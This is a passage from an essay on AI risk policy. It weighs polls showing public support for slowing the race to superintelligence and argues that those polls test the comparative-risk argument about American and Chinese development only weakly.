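In 2025, Häggström concluded from polls that a silent majority, at least in the West, wanted to slow the race to superintelligence. He cited two news articles. According to their headlines, Americans say a firm "no thank you" to AI that is smarter than humans (Vox, 2023), and the British public wants stricter AI rules than its government does (Time, 2025).

Such polls are some evidence that the public has not consented to the race. They are weaker evidence against the comparative-risk argument, because many of the people who use it also want AI to develop more slowly. To test the argument, pollsters would need to ask whether American companies should continue if Chinese companies were certain to and continuing carried a 10% or 20% chance of killing everyone. Even if Americans clearly said yes, more than 95% of the people at risk live in other countries and would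 not have been asked.
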